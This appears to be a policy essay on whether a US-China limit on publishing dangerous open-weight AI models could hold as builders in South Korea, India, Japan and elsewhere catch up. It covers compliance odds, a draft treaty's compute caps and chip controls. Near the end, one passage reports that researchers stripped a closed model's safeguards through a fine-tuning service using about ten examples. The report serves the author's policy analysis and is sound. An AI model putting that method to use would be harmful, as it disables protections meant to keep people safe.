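US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China would share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that by mid-November neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would count as an incident. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

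None of these commitments restricts what a company may train or publish. The closest is pre-release checks on advanced systems, which Bessent put on the American agenda but China's public summary did not mention. A cap on training seems far off, since Bessent also called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

Open weights would be a sensible place for the American and Chinese governments to start, since most of the open models people download are American or Chinese. If the two governments agreed on tests for dangerous abilities before their companies published weights, the tests would cover those models without any other country having to sign. Common tests also require less trust than a cap, because neither side has to stop building or reveal its best closed models. Testing would have a drawback for China, though, because it uses open models to win influence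 abroad and a failed test could delay a release.

### One release is enough

Suppose the two governments went further and banned their companies from publishing any model able to break into well-defended networks. One release by a builder in a third country would defeat the ban. A climate treaty keeps most of its value if nine in ten countries cut their emissions, but a limit on publishing weights only delays access to such models until the first violation. Each additional builder able to produce such a model is one more party for negotiators to persuade and inspectors to check.

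If each of n builders keeps the limit with probability p, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them keep it is p^n:

| Number of builders | Each keeps the limit with probability 0.95 | Each keeps it with probability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Ten builders are therefore as dependable as two only if each one's risk of breaking the limit is about 1 percent instead of 5. The risk of a breach also grows over time. If each builder's 95 percent chance of staying within the limit applies to a single year, two builders have a 60 percent chance of getting through five years without a breach, and ten builders have an 8 percent chance.

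Nobody has measured the real probabilities. The calculation only shows how quickly small risks add up when a single failure is enough, and it assumes that every builder matters and decides independently.

### Which builders count

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes AI governance as a problem with a large and growing number of players, including companies, universities, states and open-source communities. But most of these players can't break a limit on an ability that no published model has. For example, a university that adapts Llama can improve its Quechua, but almost certainly can't raise its hacking skill to the level of the world's best hackers. The same is true of the distributors, the countries that adapt foreign weights.

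By August 2026, no middle-power builder had matched the best public American models, so none could have broken a limit set at that level. Motif was the closest. The other Korean developers and Cohere might also reach that level, as might Noetra and Sarvam if their plans succeed.

The United States and China also amount to more than two players. At least ten of their companies have published open-weight models: Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and Thinking Machines in the United States, and Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Xiaomi and Z.ai in China. If each company decided independently and had a 95 percent chance of keeping to the limit, there would be a 60 percent chance that all ten did. Adding the four Korean contestants from August would lower that to 49 percent.

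A government can reduce the number of players by controlling its own companies. If Washington and Beijing could each guarantee that their companies would obey, there would be two players again, with a 90 percent chance of success. Adding South Korea on the same terms would lower that chance to 86 percent, and also adding Japan, India, Canada and France would lower it to 70 percent. A law that lets the South Korean government stop a dangerous release would therefore help more than funding one fewer builder. South Korea, Japan and India don't have such a law today.

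### Builders are not independent

The assumption that builders decide independently is also doubtful. With ten builders, the chance that the limit holds could range from 50 percent, if their breaches never coincided, to 95 percent, the same as for one builder, if they always acted alike. The 60 percent chance for independent builders is therefore close to the worst case.

South Korea and Japan are American allies and buy Nvidia's chips, so American pressure could keep builders in both countries to a limit, but it could also lead both countries to reject one. After the United States cut off foreign users in June, Korean officials cited the cutoff as a reason to build frontier models at home. A second cutoff might convince several governments at once that accepting a limit had been a mistake.

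Builders also react to each other. A company that expects a rival to publish gains little by holding back, so each builder may become less likely to hold back as the number of builders grows. Elon Musk has said he joined the race to superintelligence because it would happen even without him, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. If such reasoning lowered each of ten builders' chance of holding back from 95 to 90 percent, the chance that all ten would hold back would fall from about 60 to 35 percent.

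A few unreliable builders matter more than many reliable ones. Adding eight builders that are each 99.9 percent reliable to two at 95 percent barely lowers the chance that all of them keep an agreement. Noetra may be one of the reliable ones because the Japanese state controls so much of its work, and Cohere may be another because it profits from selling access. Motif is more worrying because it publishes its weights, and the Korean government can no longer influence it by threatening to take back chips now that the ministry has eliminated it from the program.

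### How long a limit on the leaders would last

A limit that only the leaders accept lasts until the next builder reaches it, which is called the follower effect. A builder that is a year behind and improves as fast as the leaders did will reach the limit in about a year.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they estimate that the next builder would catch up in "a couple of years". *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts China about seven months behind the United States and says a country's incentive to sign may depend heavily on the gap between the first and second states. A third state close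 behind would complicate the decision for both, since each would be giving up its lead to a competitor that had not agreed to any limits.

Public scores suggest that the third state is closer than Scher and colleagues thought in 2025. Motif 3 was about three to six months behind the American leaders. But Motif also has to keep improving to close the gap, and it has far fewer people and chips. The time it needs is

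time to reach the limit = lag × (leaders' former pace ÷ follower's pace)

In August, Motif 3 was 16 points below the top model on the Artificial Analysis index, and the leaders had been gaining nearly three points a month. Motif would reach the leaders' August level in about six months at that pace, a year at half the pace, or two years at a quarter of it. An estimate of "a couple of years" is therefore reasonable if Motif improves much more slowly than the leaders, which is plausible for such a small company. The calculation treats every index point as equally hard to gain, although the last few are probably harder. It also ignores the stronger models that developers keep private, so a limit set at their level would take longer to reach.

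The lag could shrink because training keeps getting more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability has fallen threefold each year. Bae thought a Mythos-class model would need 10,000 Vera Rubin processors in 2026. If the trend continued, it would need about 3,300 a year later and 1,100 after two years. Each finalist in the older Korean competition is due to have 1,000 slower GPUs, so a Korean company might reach that level by the end of the decade even if the frontier program bought no chips.

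The lag could also grow, because followers such as SK Telecom and Motif rely partly on other developers' models and datasets. Anton Leicht told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that one kind of "fast follower" does all its own research and spends almost as much as the leaders for a slightly worse model. The other kind observes or copies what the leaders do, which works only as long as the leaders let outsiders see it, and he doubts that they will.

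These two effects apply on different sides of the limit. Below it, followers can learn from models that the leaders still sell or publish. Beyond it, they would have no better model to copy and would need their own research and chips. A cap on the leaders would therefore probably let several followers reach roughly the leaders' level and then slow them down. The danger would come from a builder that could continue alone, and no middle-power company has yet shown that it can.

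A limit on publishing models, unlike a cap on training them, lets the leaders keep building stronger models in private, and their lead gives defenders time to prepare. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that an open follower four months behind would put the Americans "on a clock", since every terrorist and hostile state would have each dangerous ability four months later. Four months may be enough to fix a popular web browser, but hospitals and power companies often take longer to update old equipment, so a few extra months would be valuable even if the limit eventually failed.

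### A draft treaty applied to the national models

A full draft treaty by Scher and colleagues makes it possible to check whom a strict agreement would affect. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to hand over its training code, give inspectors access to its data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The treaty would also ban using more than 10^23 operations to further train a model that existed before it. Governments and companies could keep using existing models.

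The table applies these rules to the national models as if the treaty had been in force when their developers trained them.

| Model | Estimated training compute | Result under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| A.X K1 (SK Telecom) | 2.0 × 10^24 | Banned |
| K-EXAONE (LG AI Research) | 1.4–2.8 × 10^24 | Banned |
| A.X K2 (SK Telecom) | 1.6 × 10^24 | Banned |
| Motif 3 (Motif Technologies) | 0.99 × 10^24 | Probably banned |
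| Sarvam 105B (Sarvam AI) | 0.6–1.2 × 10^24 | Uncertain |
| LLM-jp-4.1, 8.6B version (NII) | about 0.6 × 10^24 | Allowed with approval |
| Latam-GPT (CENIA) | 1.2 × 10^23 of further training | Banned |

Motif 3 is just under the main threshold by the simple formula, but counting the operations the formula leaves out would probably push it over. The LLM-jp figure assumes that NII used the same 11.7 trillion tokens as for its first LLM-jp-4 models.

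Surprisingly, Latam-GPT's developers would have broken the treaty, even though the model is a cheap adaptation of Llama. K-EXAONE 2.0 would have had the same problem on a larger scale, since LG made it by continuing to train an existing model. It has 37 billion active parameters, so LG could have trained it on only about 450 billion tokens before reaching the limit. The rule makes some sense, because a strict cap on new models would achieve little if developers could keep improving old ones indefinitely. But it would apply the same ban to a language project in Chile as to the developers most likely to reach the frontier.

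The draft would require inspections in many more places than there are builders. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Turkey's EVREN, which has 64 H200s and mostly hosts other people's models, would exceed that limit several times over. Scher and colleagues set the limit low so that nobody could secretly do a large training run on unmonitored chips. At their full advertised speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations.

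*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists other proposed limits, from 10^21 operations (Miotti and Wasil) to 10^25 (the campaign group PauseAI). The limit negotiators choose will determine how many builders an agreement affects. A limit of 10^24 would stop most of the Korean developers. None of the national models reaches 10^25, so a limit there would not affect their developers for now.

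Countries would accept the higher threshold more easily, but it would not last as long. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, then in about two years a developer will be able to do with 10^24 operations what takes 10^25 today. To keep the permitted ability constant, negotiators would have to lower the threshold tenfold every two years or so, covering more builders each time. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that makes training more efficient. They consider this ban regrettable but necessary, and it would be among the hardest parts of the plan to explain to university researchers in countries such as India.

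### Who would accept American and Chinese inspectors?

Under the draft treaty, an executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Each could veto the technical body's decisions, and more countries could join later. Scher and colleagues start with two members because fewer parties can respond faster when the technology changes. Starting with two also keeps the negotiation small, even if a hundred countries sign.

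South Korea, India and Japan started their programs to depend less on foreign decisions. Under the draft treaty, Sarvam would need permission from an American and a Chinese official to train a mid-sized model for Indian languages. India never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory because five states may keep weapons that the others must give up. An AI treaty run by the two leading builders would invite the same complaint.

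In return, Scher and colleagues would let members share in security benefits and use AI infrastructure for permitted purposes, while non-members would lose access to advanced chips. The technical body could also exempt activities it considered safe. A government might accept an exemption for small language models more readily if it had a say in writing the rules. That is a reason to give South Korea and India council seats early, even though each new member with a veto would slow decisions.

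*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests another way to limit the number of parties: Washington and Beijing reach an agreement, and each brings in its allies. The paper warns that this would stop working if development spread to more places, because there would be more independent actors to satisfy. The warning seems most relevant to India, which belongs to neither camp. Japan and South Korea would be easier for Washington to bring in, though the June restrictions have made that harder.

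The existing blocs are not cleanly separated either. Japan, South Korea and the European Union are among the 24 members of Pax Silica, an American-led group for AI supply chains. In July 2026 China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, and Kazakhstan joined both groups. Brookings describes a draft American letter warning members of Pax Silica against joining "duplicative initiatives", though it is unclear whether the State Department sent it. If Washington treats independent cooperation among its allies as disloyalty, they may still sign its agreements, but it will have less reason to expect their help.

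How much extra builders hinder agreement depends partly on how worried the great powers are. Scher and colleagues believe that a coalition led by an extremely worried United States and China could persuade or pressure everyone else. *The Closing Window* similarly predicts that leaders worried enough to restrain themselves would be worried enough to enforce the limit on others. That is believable for a ban on something both governments think could destroy them, but less so for a modest rule on publishing models that help hackers. Washington is unlikely to sanction South Korea over one risky release, so extra builders are a bigger obstacle to modest limits than to extreme ones.

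### Few builders, public money and foreign chips

An optimist could reply that the middle-power builders are easy to find and control. There are perhaps a dozen serious ones, so an inspector would know where to go. Nearly all of them use American chips. Most have also accepted public money, so a ministry could write the limit into its next funding contract.

Secret breaches of a limit are unlikely because a frontier training run takes thousands of chips and many specialists. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to contribute to the research. But a government that thinks the rules are unfair may openly let its company publish a model anyway.

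Public money gives a government less control as companies find other investors. Sarvam's private backers have put in several times as much as the state, and Motif is developing its next model even though it lost its place in the Korean competition. Even where the state pays for everything, it may not want to hold back a model it has sponsored.

Chips give outsiders more control, at least over the largest projects. The Korean frontier program and Noetra both need processors that Nvidia has not yet delivered, so Washington could make delivery conditional on their accepting a limit. It already uses chip supply to restrict China. In November 2026 the H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy with a licence, and the Commerce Department had just tightened the rules on renting chips in other countries, according to AsiaOne.

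This control weakens once the chips arrive. It is also weak for smaller training runs, because Motif trained Motif 3 on 768 chips and India's mission already has far more. Export controls could therefore delay a Korean or Japanese attempt at 10^26 operations, but they can no longer prevent more models of Motif 3's size.

Brookings points out that American AI also relies on Japanese materials and equipment, Korean memory chips and European lithography machines, which print the circuits. It advises against using these dependencies as weapons. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, thinks countries that supply such inputs might even try to halt AI development if they felt threatened enough, although doing so would be economically suicidal. Washington therefore has to be careful about how hard it pushes Seoul and Tokyo.

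### Stronger Chinese models are already available

Stronger Chinese open-weight models already exist, so another open model from South Korea or India may not add to the danger. On this view, anyone worried about open weights should be talking to the Chinese government.

That is correct today, while there is no agreement and the middle powers matter little. It would stop being correct if a US–China limit took effect, because the middle powers would then matter most. If Chinese companies stopped publishing stronger models, the next open model above the limit would have to come from somewhere else, and Motif 3 was only two to six weeks behind the best Chinese open models of the time.

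The availability of Chinese models also affects whether other countries build their own. Brookings notes that anyone can get near-frontier Chinese weights at very low cost, which weakens the commercial case for spending heavily on another general model. If China closed its models under an agreement, that case would strengthen, and governments that had been content to adapt Qwen would have a new reason to pay for training from scratch. A limit agreed by two countries could therefore lead more countries to build their own models.

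The two powers could reduce this effect by leaving weaker models open. Most uses governments care about, such as translating forms or answering questions about benefits, don't need a model that can break into networks. Countries with a reliable supply of good models below the limit would have less reason to build their own above it.

### Should middle powers build at all?

Leicht thinks AI safety advocates in middle powers have chosen the wrong goal. They try to influence American and Chinese developers through domestic laws, UN declarations and treaties, but he sees no way the US government would let another country dictate what it does on AI. As evidence he cites the EU's AI Act, whose enforcement has been delayed several times, and the threat of American retaliation if the rules became a real burden. He would rather these countries protect themselves against criminals who misuse AI, invest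 in defensive technology and secure a place in the supply chain.

He also thinks the risk of creating "another party to the AI race" is a bad reason to oppose European model building, though he considers the economic cost a sound one. Yet his own remark about the four-month clock explains why another party could matter. The two positions are consistent if he is right that followers will drop out once they can no longer copy the leaders. Motif's low costs are some evidence against him at the current level, but they are little guide to whether a small company could continue alone.

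His advice on defence is useful whatever happens to the followers. Better-protected networks reduce the damage when a limit fails, and a government can pay for them without anyone else's consent. His scepticism about controlling American developers is less convincing as a reason for South Korea to leave its own developers alone, because the Korean government has far more influence over SK Telecom than over OpenAI.

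Chatham House offers middle powers four strategies, which would affect an agreement differently. A country could specialise in one part of the supply chain, which adds no builder. It could align with one superpower, committing fully to that country's systems in exchange for guaranteed access and lower costs. That would keep the number of parties small, but the June restrictions made this option less attractive. It could hedge by using AI from several countries, which requires no domestic builder but depends on foreign builders continuing to sell. Or it could share sovereignty with other middle powers.

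Brookings favours "modular sovereignty", in which countries pool the expensive parts of AI development, including major training runs, and each controls its own applications. One joint developer would be easier to inspect than five national ones, and its members would have to agree before it published anything. But it would also be much more capable than any of the national developers, and it might reach the frontier, which they probably can't do separately.

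The cost makes a joint frontier project unlikely for now. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a competitive one would take about $500 billion over four years, split among Europe, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan and South Korea. That is more than a hundred times what South Korea has set aside for its own frontier program. He thinks the countries could afford it but knows of no treasury that would happily pay its share, particularly without a clear market for the model. A smaller joint project that built models well below the frontier and shared the costs of testing them would bring some of the same savings without adding a new frontier competitor.

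Building models might also give a country more influence over an agreement. Leicht allows that middle powers in a strong position could become "a real third center of gravity" and affect AI development. A state with a capable builder has something to give up in a negotiation, while a state without one can mainly offer support. But the state with a builder also has more to lose, and it has a company that will lobby against the deal.

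Countries that never build their own models can still help others reach agreement. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that middle powers cannot enforce a pause but can convene talks and draft standards that rivals would not propose to each other. The US–China incident channel could use such help, since the two governments have not publicly defined an incident. Singapore or Australia could draft a definition so that neither government would have to accept the other's.

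### Could restrictions make things worse?

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open models may just move the danger where nobody can see it. Most countries lack the chips to train their own models, so open weights are one of their few routes to AI that they control. If they lost that route without a replacement, people would turn to unauthorised tools, offshore providers and smuggled hardware. He cites a network that American prosecutors broke up in 2025 after it had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

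He also doubts that closing the weights solves the problem it is meant to solve. Researchers removed a closed model's safeguards through OpenAI's own customisation service, using as few as ten training examples and spending less than 20 cents. Closed models can therefore have the same weakness as open ones when the company lets customers train them. But the company, unlike a publisher of weights, can still refuse suspicious training data or shut down the service.

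The evidence on displacement is stronger for ordinary AI than for new dangerous abilities. If a government banned Qwen, its citizens would find copies within minutes, because millions already exist. But there would be no copies of models above some level of capability if developers never published any. People could still steal such a model or build their own, but both are much harder than downloading one. Gomes's argument is therefore more persuasive against banning existing models than against withholding stronger ones.

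His alternative is to control the hardware. Chips could record and report large training runs, or block unauthorized ones, and an international body somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee the system. Countries could keep using open weights. The plan would also change whom negotiators have to persuade, since a few companies design the most advanced AI chips and factories in Taiwan make most of them. Another builder in Seoul or Mumbai would matter less if its chips enforced the limit.

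The technology is not ready, and Gomes acknowledges that it is difficult to deal with older chips that lack such controls and to protect civil liberties. The delay matters because South Korea and Japan plan to install their largest clusters in the next two years. If those processors arrive without the controls, inspectors will have to monitor them in person for as long as they run.
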